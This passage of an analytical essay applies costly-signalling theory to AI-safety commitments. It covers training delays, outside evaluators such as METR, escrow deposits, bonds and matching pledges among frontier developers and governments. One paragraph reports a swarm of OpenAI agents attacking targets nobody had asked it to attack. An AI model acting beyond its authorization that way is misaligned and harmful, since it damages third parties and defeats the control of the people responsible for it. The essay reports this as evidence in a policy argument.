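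Two weeks is also well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every developer. Häggström takes this as proof that Anthropic won't accept the longer wait unless its competitors do.

As a signal, the wait has one advantage over a fixed sum of money, because it becomes more costly as progress speeds up. The wait would take up a tenth of each cycle if Anthropic produced a frontier model every 140 days, and half if it produced one every 28 days. But the temptation to skip it would grow at the same rate, so a receiver should apply a heavier commitment discount to later waits than to the first.

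Anthropic has done little so far to reduce that discount. It adopted the wait "as an experiment", so it could end the wait without breaking its word. Amodei calls the company's measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". The company could formalize the wait through an agreement that gives an outsider some power over when it ends.

#### What outsiders can observe

Anthropic decides for itself whether its misuse filters are good enough to justify releasing a new model. Outsiders can see whether it has released the model, but not whether the filters are good enough.

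The training delay is harder to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models, in which case a gap before the next would be part of its normal cycle. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were fake. That is plausible, since many employees must know what the largest computing clusters are doing, but outsiders still have no direct evidence that Anthropic is complying.

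To check the 14-day wait, an observer would need to know when training ended, whether the model counted as advancing the frontier, and what every team used it for. The same work on a model's reasoning might serve a safety study or make its successor more capable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, an independent evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it can't share information about computing power and training with the public, partly for commercial reasons. METR is therefore in a much better position than the public to notice if Anthropic skips a wait.

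Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are socially close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop a breach. They matter less for reporting one, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic removed METR and would draw their own conclusions. The social ties are more worrying, since a friendly observer may give the company the benefit of the doubt.

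Published measurements could also help. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) released a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist had done the same. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A long pause in training might show up as a flat stretch in the line, but a six-week pause would be hard to spot. The company also supplies the data itself. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could hold its loss steady and still make its models much more capable.

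### Budgets and mandates of public AI institutes

Governments also pay in installments, and outsiders can usually check their spending. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government said it would continue the institute's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Few AI commitments have such a clearly stated time horizon and escape clause.

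Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and could have stopped the payments. The new government kept the institute, which reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025. This is decent evidence that British support doesn't depend on one party. But in February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and free speech.

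The American institute began at the same time with much less money, as Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for dangers to national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. Under its orders, it must also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

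Both institutes outlasted a change of government, but the purpose of their funding changed, and in Washington it changed a great deal. A foreign government that had watched only whether the American institute survived would have missed most of this. A receiver therefore has to ask both whether next year's payment will arrive and what it will buy. A mandate written into law is somewhat harder to change than one set by a minister, although a legislature can still rewrite it.

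### The running cost of verification

Verification and chip accounting, CSET's other examples of installment costs, fit the definition better than a delayed release does. A state that lets inspectors count its chips bears the expense every year, whether or not it secretly plans to break the agreement.

Inspections needn't be expensive. If an agreement put ten inspectors in each of a country's 50 biggest data centers, at $250,000 a year per inspector, they would cost $125 million a year, roughly the same order of magnitude as what the International Atomic Energy Agency spends on nuclear inspections worldwide. Lost secrecy and disruption are bigger burdens than the expense. Each visit gives a rival another chance to learn how the chips are connected or what they are running.

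Verification has an advantage over a safety budget because it costs a cheating state more than an honest one. The cheating state has to pay for the inspections and also for hiding a second set of data centers. Spence's condition requires this difference in cost, and most installment costs lack it.

A missed installment is also easy to notice and hard to make up. In 2022, Iran removed cameras the nuclear agency had been using to monitor its centrifuge production. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made. Chip records would have the same weakness. If a country stopped the count for six months, returning inspectors could count the chips in front of them but couldn't tell how many had gone elsewhere. Rivals would treat the gap as a warning, which gives a state some reason to keep the count going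 even without an exit fee.

Installment costs have to continue for as long as the temptation to cheat lasts. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed on-site inspections for only thirteen years after it took effect, so they ended in 2001 while the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, inspections were no longer allowed, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

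## Reducible costs: costs recovered by those who keep their word

The sender pays a reducible cost at once and earns the money back by keeping its word, whereas with an installment cost the receiver has to trust the sender to go on paying. Participants in Quek's survey found threats backed by reducible costs more credible even when the cost was small. But many investments in AI safety pay off for any developer that makes them, so they are weak evidence of which developers will keep a promise.

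### Three ways to offset the cost

Quek is writing about threats of war, where the sender recovers its cost by fighting. One way to send such a signal is to pay for part of the war in advance. If a state expects a war to cost 20 and spends 8 of that on supplies beforehand, fighting will cost it only 12 more. The total is the same, but the 8 is wasted if the state backs down. Quek points out that the same spending would not work as a signal once the war had begun.

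The sender can also buy something that makes a war less costly. Quek's main example is civil defense. Shelters do little to help an army win battles, but they would save civilians, so a leader who has built them can threaten war more believably. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, President Kennedy started a civil defense program, planned fallout shelters and asked Congress for more forces. The political scientist Robert Jervis was puzzled that governments signal with moves like Kennedy's, which were cheap and hardly improved the American military position. Quek answers that such moves reduce what a war would cost the sender. This explanation fits finished shelters better than planned ones, which would have protected nobody that summer.

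The benefit can also be political. A government that raises taxes to pay for defense loses support at first, but if it then fights a war, voters may decide it was right to prepare. An opponent would find it hard to estimate how much support the government would regain, since that depends on how voters would judge the taxes after a war that hasn't happened.

### The game with a recoverable cost

In an appendix, Quek adds reducible costs to Fearon's game. The defender pays *m* when it sends the signal and recovers a share *s* of it by fighting. The payoffs compare as follows:

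| Outcome | Sunk cost | Tied hands | Reducible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | *v* − *m* | *v* | *v* − *m* |
| Challenge, defender backs down | −*m* | −*m* | −*m* |
| Challenge, defender fights | *pv* − *c* − *m* | *pv* − *c* | *pv* − *c* − (1 − *s*)*m* |

The defender fights if *pv* − *c* > −*sm*. This is the condition for a sunk cost if the defender recovers nothing, and for tied hands if it recovers everything.

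In the earlier example, fighting was worth −5 to the unresolved defender. Suppose that defender pays 10 for its signal and can recover some of it by fighting. If it can recover all 10, it fights, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. If it can recover only 4, it backs down, because fighting would leave it with −11 and backing down leaves it with −10. The signal commits this defender to fight only if it can recover more than half of the cost.

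Even a fully recoverable cost leaves a defender worse off than tying hands, because a defender who is not challenged never recovers it. When one challenger in five was determined to fight, tying hands with a stake of 10 gave the resolved defender 86 on average and the unresolved one 23. A recoverable cost of 10 gave them 78 and 15.

The extra expense keeps out some bluffers. A defender that values the good at only 4 gains 1.2 on average by staking 10 and backing down if tested. If it has to pay the 10 in advance, it would lose 6.8 on average, so it stays silent.

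Quek suggests that reducible costs may add less to the risk of war than military signals that shift the balance of power. In this example, however, the chance of war is 20% with either reducible costs or tied hands, because in both cases the resolved and the unresolved defender send the signal and fight if challenged.

### From threats to restraint

A sender that promises restraint needs a signal whose cost it recovers by holding back, so building shelters would undermine its promise. Quek quotes Carl Spaatz, who had led the US Air Force, as arguing that Soviet civilian shelters could be among the best indicators of Soviet intentions.

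Each of Quek's three methods has a counterpart for signaling restraint. A developer that rents its computing power could prepay part of a pause by buying the right to suspend its leases without a penalty. The fee would be wasted if the developer raced ahead. A cash reserve wouldn't have the same effect, because the developer could spend it on racing.

A developer could make a pause cheaper by keeping an older model ready to serve customers if it had to withdraw a new one. This would also help during ordinary outages, so a developer with no intention of pausing might do it too. The political benefit is the least reliable, because voters can't see an accident that never happened and so may not thank the government that prevented it by restricting AI companies.

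Like a threat, a promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous is conditional, whereas a promise never to attack a rival is not. If the danger never arises, a sincere developer has no reason to pause and so loses its lease fee, just as a defender who is never challenged loses the cost of its signal.

The strength of a reducible cost depends on how much more the sender gets back by keeping its word than by breaking it. Suppose a developer spends 50 on safety. It gets back 35 through a better product whether or not it keeps its promise, and another 10 only if it does. The developer then has only 10 at stake and would break the promise for any gain above 10.

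### CSET's examples

CSET gives three AI examples of reducible costs: more interpretable models, work on investment standards, and alternate design principles for AI systems.

**Interpretable models** have benefits that even a careless developer would want. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that understanding how models work could help people deploy them safely in high-stakes settings and defend them against attackers. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about research on making models follow their published rules. Developers and governments want that research anyway, so paying for it may reveal little unless they also publicly promise restraint.

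Interpretability can still make certain promises easier to keep. Suppose a developer has promised to examine every new model for signs of deception before releasing it, and better tools cut the examination from twelve weeks to two. The developer saves those ten weeks only if it does the examination. If it planned to skip it, it still gets the better product but saves no time. So part of the investment in interpretability is a reducible cost, but only because of the promise that goes with it.

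**Work on standards** is a weaker example because careless developers benefit from it too. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 promised to join or set up a forum for sharing safety standards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a company credit for doing either. This takes some staff time, but knowledge of the standards is useful to every member. The New York State Senate's law requires all large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so even a careless developer gains from learning the standards early. It might gain more if it used its seat to argue for weaker ones.

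The work would be a better signal if members received a certificate that customers required, and if members lost it when they broke the standard. But the signal would then be credible mostly because of the threat of losing the certificate, which is a way of tying hands. If instead the developer benefits because its competitors have to meet the same standard, its promise is closer to a matching commitment.

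**Alternate designs** could include a military drone that can't fire until a human operator turns a physical key. The state pays for the redesign upfront and doesn't get the money back by keeping its promise, so that cost is sunk. It has to pay to refit every drone only if it later breaks the promise, so the design also ties its hands. If the safeguard is only software, removing it may cost almost nothing.

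### Putting assets in escrow

A refundable deposit fits the definition better than any of these examples. In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner meets agreed conditions. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could hand over money, other assets or perhaps computing power, which it would forfeit if it used powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival.

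Escrow is attractive because the holder would already have the assets, so neither voters nor foreign governments would have to punish the United States later.

Suppose a state deposits 100, and breaking its promise would gain it 60. A jump in AI capability then raises the gain to 500. Counting from before it paid the deposit, the state ends up with:

| | Gain of 60 | Gain of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its word and recovers the deposit | 0 | 0 |
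| Breaks its word and loses the deposit | −40 | 400 |

The deposit of 100 restrains the state before the jump but is far too small afterward. To restrain the state after the jump, it would have to be at least 500, and the state would have to pay it beforehand, while breaking the promise was still worth only 60. A rival that expected the jump would not find 100 very reassuring.

#### How large to make it

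Because of the power shift problem, even 500 may be too little. If losing a given sum hurt the state only a tenth as much after the jump, the deposit would have to be 5,000. Patell and Guest doubt that any amount a government could get approved at home would deter an aggressive state with a decisive lead.

One proposal is to deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. These might keep their value, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up world domination to recover them.

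They also suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows. Each increase would be an installment, which the state could refuse to pay. The 1981 Algiers Accords, which ended the hostage crisis in Tehran, set up a similar arrangement. The agreement put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account for paying American claims, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran stopped doing so in late 1992. A missed payment would at least warn a rival, provided the rival still had time to act.

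#### When to return it

A deposit restrains its owner only until the owner gets it back. If the escrow holder returns it on a fixed date, or when AI reaches an agreed level, an aggressive state can wait until it has its money back and then attack.

The holder could instead keep the deposit for a long period after the state has developed powerful AI, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. But unless the escrow pays interest, a long wait is expensive for a sincere state too. At an interest rate of 5%, 100 returned after ten years is worth only 61 today, so the state loses 39 even if it keeps its word.

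Patell and Guest's more promising idea is a deposit that the owner can keep using. The United States could house many AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips. Otherwise, they could stay there indefinitely.

This arrangement is close to tying hands, since the owner gives up control of the chips but little of their use. The chips may also keep their deterrent value better than money does, because they are part of what gives the owner its lead. A country with 30% of its computing power abroad would lose that 30% just as it tried to exploit its advantage.

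Chips age quickly, however. If they lost a third of their value each year, a deposit worth 100 would be worth about 30 after three years, so the owner would have to keep sending new ones and would be tempted to keep the best at home. Both sides would also have to trust the host. A host that relied on American protection might not dare to seize the chips, while a less friendly one might seize them even if nobody had broken the agreement, or spy on the models running there.

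#### How to stop the owner taking it back

A state strong enough to threaten its rivals may be strong enough to take its deposit back by force. In the example, the state gains 60 by breaking its word and has deposited 100. If it has a 50% chance of recovering the deposit afterwards, it expects to lose only 50, for a net gain of 10. Once the chance of recovery exceeds 40%, the deposit no longer deters the state from breaking its word.

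Patell and Guest partly solve this by having the escrow holder destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack. The state would then have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Destroying the assets is also better than giving them to the rival, which would then have a reason to invent a breach. But the holder would have to be sure of its evidence, because it couldn't undo a mistake.

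### Bonds and deposits for AI companies

A company's deposit is easier to protect, since a developer can't send an army to recover it. The amount needed is also easier to calculate. In the earlier example, a developer made an extra $400 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model early. A deposit of just over $400 million would deter it if outsiders were certain to notice. If they noticed half the time, the deposit would have to be just over $800 million. At 5% interest, setting aside $800 million would cost the developer $40 million a year. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion could afford that, but most start-ups could not.

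*Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closest to proposing such a deposit. In its model, a company that deploys an AI agent posts a bond, and the scheme burns some or all of the money if the agent causes verified harm. The bond caps the company's liability while the agent stays within its authorized limits, but there is no cap if the agent exceeds them.

The bond can also reveal which companies are careful. Suppose a company posts a bond of 100 and loses all of it if its agent causes harm. A careful company that sees a 1% chance of harm expects to lose 1, while a careless one that sees a 20% chance expects to lose 20. If permission to run the agent is worth 10 to each, only the careful company posts the bond, which satisfies Spence's condition.

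But a company loses money from the bond when harm occurs, not when it breaks a promise, so a careless company may escape the penalty by luck while a careful one incurs it. The cap also means that an agent that stayed within its limits and did 1,000 worth of damage would cost its company only 100. A penalty imposed only after harm comes too late for a promise to pause before a model becomes dangerous.

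AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which resemble deposits, but investors put up the money instead of the developer. That money pays for the damage if an AI disaster occurs. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, estimated at 10–14% of the sum covered. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would cover $350–500 million.

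The investors would lose their money in a disaster, so the developer has no deposit at stake. Its incentive comes from the fee, which would rise or fall with an independent rating of its safety practices. If a poor rating raised the fee from 10% to 14% on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year. That ties its hands only mildly, and is far too little to stop a release worth $400 million.

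*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophes and charge each of them a compulsory fee based on its risk. Safer developers would pay less, but no developer would get its fees back, and Trout recommends using the money to help fund safety research. After a large enough disaster, few if any of those responsible could pay for the damage, so the threat of a later penalty means little. This reason for charging in advance also applies to deposits.

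Governments require bonds for some risky activities. American coal companies, for example, must post a bond before they start mining. Regulators can release up to 60% of it once the company has refilled and regraded the land, and the rest after plants have grown back. Returning the bond in stages works well for a mine because restoring the land is a job that ends, whereas a promise not to misuse AI has no end point.

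The nearest rule for AI concerns self-driving cars. Under the California DMV's rules in the *California Code of Regulations*, a manufacturer that wants to test them on public roads must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a certificate of self-insurance or a surety bond, under which another company is liable if the manufacturer doesn't pay. California kept these three options in its 2026 rules, according to Inside Global Tech. The text in the *Code* excludes "a deposit in lieu of bond".

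The rule ensures victims can collect compensation, but it doesn't make a manufacturer stake its own money on a promise. No government appears to require frontier AI developers to back their safety commitments with a refundable deposit, and no leading developer appears to have offered one.

### What a deposit adds to a penalty

A deposit has to be as large as the penalty that would tie the sender's hands, but it is easier to enforce because the holder only has to keep the money after a breach. A regulator has to go to court to collect a fine, and an audience cost depends on customers or voters who care enough to act.

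This matters most when the sender may become powerful enough to resist a later penalty. In exchange for the extra reliability, the sender goes without its money in the meantime.

A deposit would also make a public pledge harder to revise, as long as the developer couldn't rewrite the conditions for getting its money back. Suppose Anthropic had put $1 billion in escrow in 2023, to be forfeited if it dropped its promise to pause. It could still have changed its policy in 2026, but it would have lost $1 billion as well as getting some bad press. If the escrow had required only that Anthropic follow its current policy, as California's law does, the company could have dropped the promise and still got its money back.

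## Commitments that become cheaper when rivals follow

A sender that posts a deposit gets it back by behaving well, but the main cost of caution in a race is falling behind, and that cost shrinks only if rivals are cautious too. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Matching commitments are meant to relieve that pressure by linking one developer's restraint to that of the others.

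### Three ways to bring rivals along

A sender can act first and invite others to match. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed winding down the Cold War this way, through what he called graduated reciprocation. The United States would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule regardless of what Moscow had promised, and invite a response. If the Soviet Union reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

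Another option is to promise to act only if others do. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions 20% by 2020, and 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never adopted the higher target.

A sender can also act now and relax its commitment if others do not follow. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

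The designs use different forms of cost. Any competitive advantage a first mover loses before others respond is a sunk cost. A promise to act only if others do carries no cost until they act. After that, it ties the sender's hands if somebody would penalize the sender for failing to follow. A temporary halt creates installment costs, but the sender has said in advance when it may resume, so resuming doesn't break its word.

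### What it costs to go first

Let *k* be what caution costs a developer that acts alone, *r* the chance that its rivals match it, and *s* the share of the cost that remains if they do. (In the game with reducible costs, *s* stood for the share that the sender recovers.) The developer loses *k* if nobody follows and *sk* if its rivals do, so its expected cost is

(1 − *r*)*k* + *rsk* = *k*(1 − *r*(1 − *s*))

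If *k* is 100, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, the expected cost is 60. With the same numbers, the three designs compare as follows, supposing that rivals either match at once or never do, and that a developer with the right to relax gives up after a quarter of the planned slowdown:

| Design | Cost if rivals match | Cost if they don't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act first and invite others | 20 | 100 | 60 |
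| Promise to act only if others do | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Act now, relax if others don't | 20 | 25 | 22.5 |

This comparison makes the cheaper designs look better than they are, because the chance that a rival will match the commitment probably differs among the three. A rival may be more willing to slow down after seeing another developer do it. And if a developer has announced when it will abandon its commitment, its rivals can wait until then.

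A likely match makes the signal easier to send but less informative. Suppose that being believed is worth 70 to both a sincere and an insincere developer, and that the sincere one would pay another 20 for the extra safety. The sincere developer goes first if it expects to lose less than 90, and the insincere one if it expects to lose less than 70:

| Chance of a match | Expected cost of going first | Who slows down |
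|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | Neither |
| 25% | 80 | Only the sincere developer |
| 50% | 60 | Both |

At 50%, the government gets a slowdown from both developers but can't tell which of them it could trust to keep a harder promise. To interpret the signal, it has to know how likely the developer thought it was, when it acted, that rivals would match it. A promise to act only if others do is even less informative, since an insincere developer that expects every rival to keep racing can make it without expecting to have to act.

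*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety. Trust between developers raises *r*, and low exposure to losses when others don't reciprocate lowers *k*. Large shared gains from cooperation, large shared losses if everyone defects, and small gains from exploiting a careful rival all make a rival more likely to match a commitment.

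They also acknowledge that being first may matter less in AI than people assume. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. Where that is true, a company gives up much less by being the first to slow down.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Leading developers have written conditions of this kind into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

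These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Being more careful than the least careful competitor is also a weak standard. If every developer had the same clause, one reckless release could allow all the others to lower their standards to just above that developer's.

Google DeepMind has come closer to promising to act only if others do. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. Strong security at one company won't stop thieves who can steal an equally capable model from another. In such cases, when rivals don't follow, caution brings less benefit as well as costing more, and the formula leaves out the reduced benefit.

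If each company waits for the others, no one moves first. Treaties often deal with this by taking effect only once enough states have joined, so that no state has to act alone. But the condition can be too demanding. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still isn't in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several haven't.

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, which replaced its promise to pause, some of the company's restraint depends on its position in the race. Anthropic promises to delay development if it believes it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe, but only while the lead lasts. It also promises to match its competitors' safety efforts. A company that is well ahead can wait without losing much, so the promise to delay should be fairly easy to keep. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a close race. Amodei has remarked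 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the promise would seldom require a long delay. Anthropic also judges for itself how big its lead is.

A clause that releases a company if any one of its rivals defects becomes weaker as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of being careful. The chance that all of them are careful is about 51% with three rivals and 26% with six, and the expected cost of going first in the earlier example rises from 59 to 79. A developer could instead promise to continue as long as at least five of the six complied, which would raise the chance of meeting the condition to about 66%, but it would have to accept losing some ground to a holdout.

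### The statements of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out a plan that began with the kind of step Osgood described. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and called on governments to make other leading developers do the same. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and the last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments. The steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

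*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on September 12. Altman also promised to match the evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

This was a success for acting first, though the step required fairly little sacrifice. Evaluators with desks, badges and the right to publish may embarrass a company or learn its secrets, but they don't directly slow its research. The statements about pace were much vaguer. Musk's post was three words long, Hassabis said the details needed working through, and Berkowitz pointed out that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

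Going first may also have been less risky than it looked. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief said a few days later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If those contacts had made Amodei 90% sure that rivals would follow, the expected cost in the example would fall from 60 to 28, but no public evidence shows how confident he was.

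Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that *s* is close to zero. For the leading company, *s* could even be negative if a joint slowdown protected its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, so an insincere leader might have made the same proposal. Anthropic's lead doesn't make the proposal insincere, though, since the leader would also give up the most by slowing down alone.

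David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were seeking favorable regulation or trying to influence the election. Some sincere companies would fail this test. A developer that valued the extra safety at 60 would join rivals in a slowdown that cost it 20, but would refuse to slow down alone at a cost of 100. Its refusal would show only that acting alone cost more than it thought the extra safety was worth. Anthropic did take some steps alone in November, including its training delay.

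The White House also brought six of the companies together at the end of September to sign a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Because they signed together, no company had to go first. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord supported the easy part of Amodei's plan but omitted the part that would put a company behind its rivals.

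### The antitrust suit and the waiver

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are seeking an injunction and three times their losses.

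According to Stan, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' replies as the acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They object to the companies agreeing to slow down, which they say leaves customers with worse products than competition would have produced. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

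Antitrust law complicates matching commitments, because "I will slow down if you do" sounds a lot like an offer to make an agreement. A clearer and more binding condition is more useful to rivals, but it would also be stronger evidence in court. American law generally lets a company follow a competitor's lead if it decides independently, so acting first without conditions is legally safer. Good motives may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from unsafe work.

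Legal risk also makes a rival's match less valuable. If the prospect of damages added 30 to the cost of a joint slowdown in the earlier example, the share of the cost remaining after a match would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the expected cost of going first would rise from 60 to 75.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and written that the government could help by mediating, or at least by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The plaintiffs cite both remarks, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the legal risk and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

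There is little sign that the companies will get a waiver. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. The EU could not easily help either. Constantin explains that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only guidance offering some protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

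The dispute matters for signaling because a developer that promises to slow down if the law allows it may never have to do so, and an insincere developer could make the same promise without giving anything up. Altman gave up the legal excuse for OpenAI, at least for the work he said could begin at once, which made the company's sincerity easier to test. But the legal danger is real enough that a sincere company might also want a waiver first.

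A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't making a private agreement. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for such a law. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If a law were enforced, domestic rivals would be nearly certain to match the commitment, but complying would be a poor signal, just as buying a compulsory license is.

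### Warnings and matches that rivals can't check

Developers may also disagree about whether there is a danger that calls for caution. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

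The model produces a "hysteresis trap", in which both labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position in the race. As a result, even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. Sharing evidence selectively makes this worse, because a lab that discloses only its most alarming results to make the danger look more severe gives its rival a reason to distrust everything it shares.

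A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how distrust can lead a lab to ignore a true warning. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Its rival will certainly send a warning if the models are dangerous, but may also send one if they are safe, to slow the lab down. If the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would send a false warning when the models are safe, a warning raises its estimate of the danger to only 33% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). If it thinks the chance of a false warning is 10%, the same warning raises its estimate to 71%. A lab that slows down only when it thinks danger is more likely than not would act on the warning only in the second case.

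The model implies that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. One of the events that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown nearly meets this condition. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, and METR investigated. Anthropic could not have invented the incident, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to play it down. Others will find it harder to accept warnings that rest on a company's private tests of its own models.

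Verification is just as important after rivals have promised to match. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rivals will announce a slowdown, and a 40% chance that they would then secretly carry on, the chance of a real match is 30%. The developer's expected cost rises from 60 to 76. The nuclear cuts of 1991 had the same weakness because neither side could inspect the other's, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully carrying out its share.

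Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of AI development. The evaluators could confirm that a company has delayed a training run without revealing its secrets to competitors. This would work only if each company trusted the evaluators in its rivals' offices as well as those in its own.

### Britain's compact and talks between the United States and China

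Governments face the same difficulties with less help from courts or outside evaluators. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

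A summit gives governments a common date on which to commit, so none of them has to go first. In September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain suits that role partly because it has no AI developer to match the leading American and Chinese ones, so it would lose less from a slowdown. For the same reason, its enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether Washington or Beijing would follow.

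The G20 works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. Almost any government could endorse human control in principle, so an endorsement alone would not distinguish governments that mean to race from those that don't. Incident reporting would be more informative, because a government that reports an accident gives up some secrecy and prestige.

Safety standards would be harder to match because nobody yet knows which ones are enough. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, so two countries could adopt the same checks and both wrongly believe they are safe.

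China matters most, because Amodei makes the American companies' restraint depend on it. He argues that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were eight months, they could delay by up to eight months in total. This condition lets the American companies relax their restraint if China doesn't match it. It also gives China a reason to carry on, since every month of American restraint would bring it a month closer to catching up. Berkowitz found no comparable call in China to slow down.

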